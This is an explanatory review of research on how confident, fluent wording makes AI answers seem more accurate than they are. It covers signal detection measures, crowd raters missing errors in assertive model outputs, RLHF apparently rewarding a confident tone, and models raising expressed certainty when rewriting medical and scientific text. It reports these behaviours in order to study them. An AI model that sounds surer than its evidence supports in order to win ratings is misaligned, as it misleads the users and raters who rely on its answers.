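# Assertive and fluent wording as cues that raise the judged accuracy of AI answers

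## Judged accuracy, true accuracy and the cues between them

People often ask AI assistants questions that they could not answer themselves. An AI assistant here means a chat program built on a large language model, a system that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. Readers who cannot check an answer have to judge it by what they can see, including how it is written. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how much the writing style, especially a confident tone and polished prose, makes answers seem more accurate than they are.

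Suppose someone asks an assistant at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. The assistant might write, "I'm not certain, but I think water boils at 85 °C up there," or it might write, "Water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Mount Everest. There is no doubt about the figure." Both answers are equally wrong, since the thin air lowers the boiling point to roughly 70 °C. A physicist would reject both, but someone who remembers only that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain will find 85 °C plausible and will probably trust the confident wording more.

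Judged accuracy is how correct a reader or rater takes an answer to be. True accuracy is how correct the answer is by the best available check, such as a known solution or an expert's review. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their participants, most of them without specialist knowledge, read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33% of cases and the model had been right in 39%, which suggests they could not reliably check its answers.

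Inflation is a rise in judged accuracy that is not explained by a rise in true accuracy. It compares responses to different wordings, so it is not the same as overestimation. Readers may trust an assistant less than it deserves and still trust it more when its wording is more assertive. Measuring inflation takes care because changing an answer's tone tends to change its content too. In one of the questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then share the same velocity. When the researchers told the model to mention that it was not sure, it added a spurious reason for doubt, that the joined carts might not be moving in the same direction. That added claim, and not only the tone, could have led readers to trust the answer less. The simplest version in the study avoids this problem because it contains only the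 answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure".

Assertiveness is how certain and authoritative the wording is, whatever the content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, produced it by telling models to write "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", which added nothing to what the models knew. Text fluency is how grammatical, well organised and clearly phrased the text is. "Water it boil 85 °C on top Everest, this is sure fact" is assertive but clumsy, while the hedged answer about Everest is fluent but not assertive.

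Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in, so it depends on the reader. The same passage can feel easy to a chemist and hard to a non-chemist. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, list several things that raise it, including strong contrast between print and background, rhyme, coherence, and having met the statement before. The last of these is the source of the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer. Readers seem to notice that a text is easy to take in without being able to tell which of these sources made it so.

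Clear, well-organised wording can also help readers judge accuracy correctly. An answer might explain that air pressure on the summit is about a third of its value at sea level, and that water boils where its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air. A reader can then look up one number and catch a wrong boiling point. Here good organisation makes a wrong answer easier to reject and a right one easier to accept, which should not count as inflating judged accuracy. But more explanation does not always help. When Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations with bare statements of the answer, the long ones raised participants' confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

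### When a cue deserves trust

Cue validity is how well a surface feature, such as a confident tone, predicts correctness. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder, 2013) applies his lens model to processing fluency. People cannot directly observe some properties of the world, such as the distance of an object or the truth of a sentence, so they infer them from cues they can observe. Some cues are more valid than others. An object that hides part of another is always the nearer of the two, whereas a fine texture only suggests distance. Ideally, people would weight each cue by its validity. Unkelbach and Greifeneder use the word "bias" only for cases where weight and validity do not match.

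On this account, trusting a confident answer more than a hedged one is not necessarily a mistake. If an assistant hedged mainly when it was wrong, its tone would be an excellent cue to accuracy. Reber and Unkelbach reach a similar conclusion about processing fluency, which is a valid cue to truth if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. Fluent wording, however, can hardly help anyone choose between the answers of current chat models, because nearly all of those answers are fluent. Even in 2023, Hosking and colleagues found grammar or spelling errors in fewer than 1% of the model outputs they examined.

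A model's internal signals of confidence set a rough limit on how well a confident tone can indicate accuracy. Researchers score such signals by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Signals in that range are useful but far from perfect. In an example from the same paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean discarding more than half of its correct ones. An assistant whose tone followed its internal confidence perfectly would therefore still sound sure of some wrong answers.

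After reading ordinary model prose, people's confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers much less well than the models' own confidence does. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of participants who had read the models' default explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer assistants.

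### Discrimination and acceptance bias

A reader can err by accepting a false answer or rejecting a true one. The percentage of correct judgments combines the effects of discrimination, which is how well a reader tells correct answers from wrong ones, and acceptance bias, which is a general readiness to accept answers, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, measures the two separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example from medicine. Radiologists in the 1940s were troubled that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because some needed less evidence than others before reporting disease.

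The theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an inner impression of correctness, strong or weak. Correct answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the impressions scatter, so that some wrong answers feel better than some right ones. The reader accepts an answer when the impression passes a threshold. Let H be the share of correct answers that the reader accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. The function z turns a share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Two formulas follow:

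d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The average impression from correct answers lies z(H) above the threshold, and the average impression from wrong answers lies z(F) above it (below it, if z(F) is negative). The gap between the two averages, z(H) − z(F), is d', the measure of discrimination. The measure of acceptance bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting.

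In a hypothetical example, readers accept 70 of 100 correct answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones when the wording is plain. When the same answers are worded assertively, they accept 80 of the correct ones and 52 of the wrong ones.

| | Plain wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|
| H, share of correct answers that readers accept | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| F, share of wrong answers that readers accept | 0.40 | 0.52 |
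| d' (discrimination) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| c (acceptance bias) | −0.14 | −0.45 |

Readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) hardly changes, but they say yes more often. The formulas cannot show whether the assertive tone lowered their threshold for saying yes or made every answer, right or wrong, feel slightly more correct. Both would lead readers to the same decisions. The honest polish of the Everest explanation would instead raise H, lower F and increase d'.

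Stanislaw and Todorov note that d' is free of bias only if the impressions from right and from wrong answers both follow a bell curve with the same spread, which a simple yes-or-no task cannot test. The AUC does not need that assumption, one reason researchers who collect graded ratings often prefer it. Where the assumption holds, a d' of 0.78 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so the invented readers tell right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants of Steyvers and colleagues did.

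Studies of lie detection give real figures to compare with the invented ones. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which people without special training correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They therefore believed 53% of lies, which gives a d' of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18, a lean towards belief. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) found the opposite lean for political headlines in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* American Democrats and Republicans accepted only 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, and the average c was +0.38.

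The two measures also move separately in practice. *Bad News* is an online game that is supposed to teach players to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analysed the experiments on it and found that in all but two cases the game made players more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. Time pressure made readers worse at telling true from false without changing their overall scepticism. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried readers judged 69.6% of headlines correctly, compared with 72.7% for unhurried readers. This difference matters for remedies because a warning that makes people doubt everything will also lead them to reject good answers.

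### How often the assistant is right

How much harm a tendency to accept answers does depends on how many of the answers are wrong. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine calculates people's overall accuracy at detecting lies as their accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus their accuracy on lies times the share of lies. The same formula applies to correct and incorrect answers. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested it for lies in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. The proportion of correct judgments rose linearly with the proportion of honest messages.

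Under this rule, if half of the assistant's answers are wrong, the invented readers judge 65% of answers correctly in plain wording and 64% in assertive wording. If 90% of the answers are right, they judge 69% correctly in plain wording and 77% in assertive wording. Assertive wording starts to help when the assistant is right more than about 55% of the time. It helps with the better assistant because readers were too suspicious of it. They accepted only 67% of its answers in plain wording, though 90% were right, and assertive wording moved their acceptance rate closer to 90%.

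Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread evenly across the models' range of confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. This is a sensible way to study how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it tests inflated judgements of accuracy under nearly the least favourable conditions. Users who ask a better assistant easier questions may benefit from the same readiness to believe its answers.

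However, this gain is in average accuracy, which can be high even for a reader who trusts blindly. A reader who accepted every answer from the good assistant would judge 90% of them correctly, better than either group of invented readers, but would never catch an error. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the assertive wording leads readers to accept 90 more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones. It therefore does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than seven and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The ratio is nowhere near that high for trivia, but it could easily be far higher for a drug dose, and a confident tone helps to hide the rare serious error.

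### Ratings that compare and train models

Readers' judgments also shape the assistants themselves. Developers show people one or more answers to the same request and collect preference ratings, either by having them score each answer's overall quality or by having them choose the better one. They use these ratings to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual form of RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate highly, then adjust the chat model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. A preference rating differs from judged accuracy because a rater may like an answer for its length, its politeness or simply because it isn't a refusal. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered overall scores far more than factual errors did. They also note that raters look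 for shortcuts, and that checking facts takes more effort than noticing style. If raters reward a confident tone when they cannot check the content, RLHF trains the model to sound confident.

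## Assertive wording and ratings of factuality

RLHF can spread a confident tone only if raters mistake that tone for accuracy and training on their ratings makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for both effects.

The researchers collected three kinds of request: how-to questions, news articles to summarise, and product specifications to turn into descriptions for shoppers. Falcon, MPT, Llama 2 and two sizes of Cohere's commercial model, Command, answered them. Before each request, the researchers added an instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction told the model to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, and another told it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it did not know the topic. Two others varied complexity, calling for either short words fit for a child or long technical words. The models also answered without any added instruction,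 as a baseline, which brought the total to 1,500 answers.

Three separate groups of paid raters judged the answers. The first gave each answer a preference rating from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The second marked errors, including factual errors, repetition and inconsistency, meaning misreporting something in the request, such as a detail of the news article. The third scored tone. Using separate groups mattered because people who had just looked for errors gave quality scores that followed the errors more closely. The error group had written instructions to look facts up in Wikipedia or Google, but they probably did little of that. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

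The authors estimated true accuracy by checking 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each party found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

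The raters missed errors whatever the instruction, but they missed far more in the assertive answers. For every ten answers that the authors marked as wrong, the raters marked about six in the cautious set, two in the baseline set and one in the assertive set. The raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the authors found the reverse.

Lack of subject knowledge cannot fully explain the gap between the raters and the authors. Anyone can check a summary against the article on the same screen, yet the raters marked 2.6% of the assertive answers as inconsistent with the request, while the authors marked 19.3%. The gap was much smaller for the cautious answers, at 8.5% against 14.6%. Spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge, but the raters saw it in 1.2% of the assertive answers and the authors in 10.5%. The raters also seem to have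 read the assertive answers less critically.

Complex language did not have this effect, at least when raters were looking for factual mistakes. They marked factual errors at rates that did not differ significantly between simple and complex answers, although the authors found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

### Preference ratings and the comparison of Llama 2 with Command

Raters also preferred assertive answers. The tone group's scores for assertiveness correlated 0.68 with the quality scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, and their scores for complexity correlated 0.53. These figures measure how much raters liked an answer, not whether they believed it. The quality group may have liked firm wording, or the tone group may have found good answers firmer. The second explanation is quite plausible because the tone group was asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response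 was, and a complete recipe is more persuasive than a vague one, however the model words it.

To see whether training on such ratings makes models more assertive, Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, with the larger version of Cohere's Command, with 52 billion. Meta trained Llama 2 with on-policy RLHF, in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores. Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without this step. At any given level of quality, raters found Llama 2 more assertive than the other models and Command 52B the most modest. Llama 2's style also changed much more when the hidden instruction changed.

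The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary. Different companies built the two models from different data, and one model is four times the size of the other. The researchers also gave Llama 2 a standing instruction to be a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant", while Command used an internal template that Cohere does not disclose. Most importantly, both companies trained their models on human preferences, so the study compares two ways of using those preferences and has no model trained without them. Llama 2 had the firmer tone, but raters gave its answers a lower average quality score, 3.52 against 3.72 for Command 52B. A proper test would train copies of one base model with and without RLHF and compare how assertive they become.

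Command's position shows that raters can rate a model highly without finding it especially assertive. Quality and assertiveness go together on average, but a developer can aim for one without accepting the other.

### What else the instructions changed

The error rates are not proof that assertive wording raises judged accuracy whatever the content, because the instruction to be cautious changed the content too. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues removed the refusals before comparing the tones, and they report that the conclusions are much the same with the refusals left in. Even so, the comparison is uneven, because it leaves out about a quarter of the cautious models' requests, perhaps the hardest ones, but very few of the baseline models' requests.

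The cautious answers that remained were shorter and made fewer factual claims, which the authors give as the reason for their lower true error rate. They were also less useful. Command's cautious reply to a question about making sloe gin began with an admission that it did not know much about sloe gin, then described how to make ordinary gin. Both the raters and the authors marked 14.6% of the cautious answers as off topic, while the authors marked only 5.3% of the assertive answers as off topic.

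An unhelpful answer can seem less accurate than it is. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers included answers that a model had written to a different request. Raters reported more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though the guidance told them to judge facts regardless of the request. General disappointment with the answer may also explain some of the extra errors they reported in cautious answers.

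The authors' own check also has weaknesses. The three experts had themselves proposed that assertiveness misleads raters, and they could see the tone of each answer as they checked it. They concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The sample is also small. If they spread the 300 answers evenly over the five versions of the instruction, each percentage rests on 60 answers at most. The gap between 24.6% and 12.5% is then about 14 wrong answers against 6, which could be due to chance.

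The two sets of judgments still disagree. If the raters' verdicts had followed true accuracy, the assertive answers would have contained errors about a third as often as the cautious ones. The authors found errors in them twice as often, and it is hard to see how a small sample and slightly stricter judging could explain that difference. The instruction added nothing to what the models knew, and it inflated the perceived accuracy of their answers without making them more accurate. The cause, though, combines firmer wording, fuller answers and fewer evasions. Which of these mattered most makes little difference to someone who ranks models by crowd ratings of factuality, but isolating the effect of wording takes experiments that keep the content of the answer the same.

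### Confidence labels on an unchanged answer

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *When Should I Trust This?*, a study of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds, then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a badly wrong one, such as an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

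About 4,100 of the participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer. Right and wrong answers could each carry either sign, so the sign did not indicate whether an answer was right.

Readers rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence sign at 3.77 on average, and answers with a low-confidence sign at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so an uninformative confidence sign changed ratings about as much as the correctness of the answer did. Both effects were small, since 0.15 points is roughly a sixth of the usual spread between readers. Wrong answers still scored well above the middle of the scale.

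The researchers found no interaction between confidence and correctness, which means that high confidence raised ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, that looks like a change in acceptance bias (c) rather than discrimination (d'). Even a sample of this size could have missed an interaction half as large as the effect itself, so the result does not rule out a small change in discrimination. Participants' ratings of whether the chatbot gave them enough information to evaluate the answer were also nearly the same for high confidence (3.43) and low (3.39).

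Warren and colleagues had first interviewed eight AI users, and the interviews suggest why a bare label could have this effect. Some interviewees understood confidence as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as its faithfulness to a source. One took high confidence to mean that the checking was already done ("you double-checked, you verified"). A person who reads the label that way has little reason to check the answer.

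The experiment is less direct as evidence about wording. Three of the four signs appeared below the answer and left its text unchanged. The fourth changed both the tone of the text and the evidence it offered. The confident version of the gardening answer opened with a claim that plant experts agreed, and the doubtful version warned that few sources gave the same instructions. A reader who gives weight to expert agreement is responding to (false) information as well as tone. The effects of the four signs did not differ significantly. The analysis also compared high confidence with low, so it does not show whether high confidence raised judged accuracy or low confidence lowered it.

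*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use such labels. Its 184 participants solved 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted every suggestion. Half the suggestions were right, compared with about 26% of answers in a pilot study where people worked alone. In eight puzzles the stated confidence was high for a right suggestion and low for a wrong one. In seven it was reversed, and in the remaining five it was moderate.

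Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where confidence matched correctness and by 2 points where it did not. Fregosi and colleagues suspect that participants partly sensed when the labels were misleading, since they rated the matched suggestions as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that people followed the confident suggestions and ignored the hesitant ones, which helps only when the labels match correctness. Two measures of bias fit this explanation well. The first compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it, and it was 0.46 when the wrong advice carried high confidence and 0.14 when it carried low confidence. The second compares how often people kept a wrong answer with how often they accepted the right advice, and it was about 6 for low-confidence advice and about 0.5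 for high-confidence advice. Underconfident labels thus did harm too, by leading people to reject correct advice.

How useful people found the advice also depended much more on how confident it sounded (2.48 for high confidence, 1.87 for low) than on whether the confidence was justified. This preference was consistent with their behaviour.

The design has a flaw that its authors acknowledge in part. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same suggestion and label on each. If a puzzle had an especially tempting wrong answer, its influence would therefore look like an effect of the label. The results show some sign of this, because wrong advice misled people least when it carried moderate confidence (0.07). If only the label mattered, the figure for moderate confidence should have fallen between those for low and high confidence.

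### Hedged, plain and emphatic statements

The strictest way to isolate the effect of wording is to change only the words that express certainty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this by giving readers an explanation in one of three tones, using "may" and "perhaps", "likely" and "suggests", or "definitely" and "without doubt". The tone is chosen at random, whether or not the explanation contains an error.

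In a similar study, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a plain version of each answer. The model then rewrote it in a hedged version, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and an emphatic one, with words such as "undoubtedly", while keeping the position and the facts. They also varied detail, so that some answers had one citation and one key fact and others had several citations, facts and statistics. The 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For each one, they rated their belief or agreement on a slider from 0 to 100, read the AI's response, and set the slider again.

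Participants moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after hedged answers, 15.6 after plain answers and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Compared with hedged wording, plain wording also made people more likely to change sides, but emphatic wording did not. More detail independently increased both the size of the shift and the odds of changing sides. The most persuasive answers were detailed and stated their case without comment on how sure the AI was.

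Wu and colleagues call the plain tone "medium confidence", which can mislead, because most readers would call a sentence like "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level" assertive, though it contains no hedge and no emphasis. If plain wording counts as assertive, the experiment shows mainly that hedging makes an answer less influential and that adding "undoubtedly" does not make it more so. The second finding is less certain, because Wu and colleagues' statistical analysis compared plain and emphatic wording each with hedged wording, but not with each other. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is weak evidence for a gain from emphasis. Raters marked 2.2% of the assertive answers as wrong and 4.3% of the baseline ones, but with about 300 answers to each instruction, that is roughly 6 answers against 13, and the instruction had changed more than the emphasis.

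Participants ended up further from the AI's position than they began in about 23% of the trials with hedged answers, compared with about 17.5% for both plain and emphatic answers. Some of them had misunderstood the AI. Participants mistook its position in about one trial in ten, and those who did were much more likely to move away from it.

The AI was always right on the factual claims, though the participants did not know it. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its answers. Belief gained from wording alone is still inflated, even when it brings people closer to the truth. But the experiment cannot show whether plain wording would have made an error just as convincing. The researchers also excluded ten participants who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, which may have removed some of the people the AI persuaded least.

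### How models add certainty when they rewrite

People often ask an assistant to summarise or simplify someone else's text, and the original author may have chosen "may" or "suggests" because the evidence was weak. A model that drops such a hedge removes a cue that gives readers some information about the claim's accuracy. If hedged statements persuade less, dropping the hedge would also make the claim more persuasive.

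Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They took 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, and asked five models either to paraphrase them or to rewrite them for a wider audience (*New York Times* readers for the scientific sentences, patients for the medical ones). Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without knowing which was the original. To test this judge, the researchers asked 129 people to judge 240 of the pairs. The people agreed with one another only weakly, and the model's judgments matched their average opinion better than a typical participant's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34).

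The changes are usually small. In one example, a radiologist had noted extra space behind the breastbone and listed chronic lung disease as one of the possible explanations. The model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. In the news versions, models added openings such as "Researchers have" and replaced careful verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered". None of these edits introduces a new topic or an obviously false statement, so a check for factual errors could easily miss them.

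Across the four tasks, the models changed the expressed certainty of between 30% and 49% of the sentences on average. The rate was highest in news rewriting, at about 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini 3.1 model. Human journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 23.9% of cases, although they were not working to the same instructions. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, Llama 3.3 raised and lowered the certainty of scientific sentences about equally often, and it lowered the certainty of medical sentences more often than it raised it. GPT-5.4 nano also showed no tendency to raise certainty more often than lower it in science.

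Larger models still often changed the certainty of what they rewrote. Claude Opus 4.7 altered the certainty of 55.7% of the news sentences, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, and GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. Models were also told to preserve the original certainty, in addition to keeping the meaning and adding nothing unsupported. This removed the tendency to increase certainty, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from their originals, with increases and decreases about equally common.

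It is unclear why models do this. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims that they already accept, and found no meaningful correlation. Another possibility is that the models have learned the habits of each genre, and popular science writing favours firm statements. A third is RLHF. Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared base models with instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained ones on question answering and found that a preference for strong expressions of certainty emerged after RLHF. They also found that reward models and human preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. This is better evidence than the comparison of Llama 2 with Command because it covers successive stages of training, but it concerns question answering, and models may strengthen claims in rewriting for other reasons.

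Repeated rewriting can make the distortion worse. When Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times, most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, but changes to the medical sentences accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one round and 40% after five. X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific sentences, so more were left to remove in each round.

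Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on "the important parts" of a text to a fresh copy of itself, and so on for 100 steps. In one study they wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps all were around 4.4, with the hedged versions more assertive than before and the extreme ones less so.

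This only partly matches the tendency Belem's group found for models to make text sound more certain. The two studies used different instructions and texts, and Belem's group also saw models tone down some of the most certain sentences, though less often than they strengthened uncertain ones. Both studies found that rewriting makes hedged text sound surer. In the chains, hedged text ended up sounding almost as sure as text that had started out as a boast (4.29 against 4.54).

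Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either original texts or the versions that came out of the chains, with about 200 participants for each kind of content. Readers rated the relayed versions as more credible and more polished, but they recalled the facts in them less well. The higher credibility ratings fit the idea that losing hedges makes a text more believable, but they don't show that hedges were the reason, because the chains changed other things too. In the study that tracked a news article, the chains cut it from 195 words to about 50 and removed most of its quotations and percentages along with its qualifications. A short, tidy text may seem credible for reasons unrelated to how certain it sounds.

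## Processing fluency and the illusory truth effect

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how ease of processing and repetition affect belief, mostly with single sentences. They found two effects that later writers often treat as one. People judge a statement truer when they have met it before, which is the illusory truth effect. They sometimes also judge a new statement truer when it is easy to read. Both effects could make AI answers seem more accurate, but the evidence for repetition is much stronger than the evidence for easy reading.

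### Repeated statements

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate 60 statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts from surely false to surely true. The statements sounded plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. One false example, given in the later paper *That's just like, your opinion, man*, is "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". The students gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time and others new. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the new ones.

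Researchers measure the illusory truth effect either by how much a person's truth rating of a statement rises when they see it again, or by how much higher people rate repeated statements than new ones in the same session. In *The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) found an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations of the ratings on the first measure and about 0.50 on the second. The second may be larger because an unfamiliar statement looks less credible beside familiar ones.

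Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing from the literature. The researchers corrected for this and estimated that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. If a reader accepts half of all new statements and impressions of truth follow a bell curve, a shift of that size raises acceptance of repeated statements to about 64%.

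The average hides large differences between kinds of study:

| Kind of study | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| People only read or heard the statement at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| People judged its truth at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
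| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Final judgment more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
| A cue at first meeting marked it as false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

Studies differ in several of these ways at once, so the rows are not controlled comparisons. The figure for different wording is especially uncertain and does not differ significantly from the figure for identical wording. But the effect of judging truth at the first encounter remained when the researchers accounted for the other differences.

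Repetition raised ratings of true statements by 0.46 and of false ones by 0.33, and the difference between these increases was not significant. Repetition therefore seems to make people more inclined to accept statements in general, without much changing how well they tell true ones from false ones.

Repetition can also make people like things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, point out that most studies of illusory truth never check whether repetition raises truth ratings specifically or all ratings. They tested this by having four language models rate repeated and new statements for truth, importance, sentiment and interest. Repetition had an effect specific to truth in Gemma 3 4B, raised all the ratings in Qwen2.5 7B and did not raise truth ratings in GPT-5-nano. These results are weak evidence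 about people, but the same check on human readers would help to separate believing an answer from preferring it.

### Ease of reading without repetition

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested ease of reading without repetition. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in red or blue, which was easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which was harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Colour was unrelated to accuracy, so the extra belief was unwarranted. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, which by the same calculation as before would raise acceptance from 50% to about 55%.

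Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) reported a larger effect, of about 0.51, when an easy-to-read statement followed several that were hard to read. They proposed that people notice ease mainly when it surprises them. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this finding in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but did not judge them truer, even after an unexpected switch from low to high contrast. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

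*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other sources of ease, including fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Like colour, these don't change the words themselves, so they are very different from the ease that a language model produces through its wording.

Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) tested the effect of word choice. In one experiment, he replaced many of the words in graduate application essays with the longest synonyms he could find in a thesaurus. Readers found these versions harder to understand and were less willing to admit the applicant. In another, readers of a passage by Descartes thought the author more intelligent when they read the simpler of two translations. Simplifying the vocabulary of a dissertation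 abstract also improved readers' opinion of its author.

These results suggest that readers think better of a writer whose prose is plain and easy to read. However, Oppenheimer measured what readers thought of the author, not whether they believed particular claims. A thesaurus also tends to supply words that do not quite fit, so readers may have rated the applicants lower for misusing words as well as for being hard to follow. Readers also do not always rate difficult writing lower. In the experiment with assertive system prompts, raters gave higher quality scores to answers that other raters found more complex.

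### Why ease or repetition might feel like truth

The simplest explanation is that people take ease of processing as a sign of truth. Schwarz (2018) argues that this feeling of ease contributes to judgments of both beauty and truth, even when it comes from something incidental to the statement. If so, better grammar, shorter sentences and a clean layout should all make an AI answer seem more accurate on first reading, and should help wrong answers as much as right ones.

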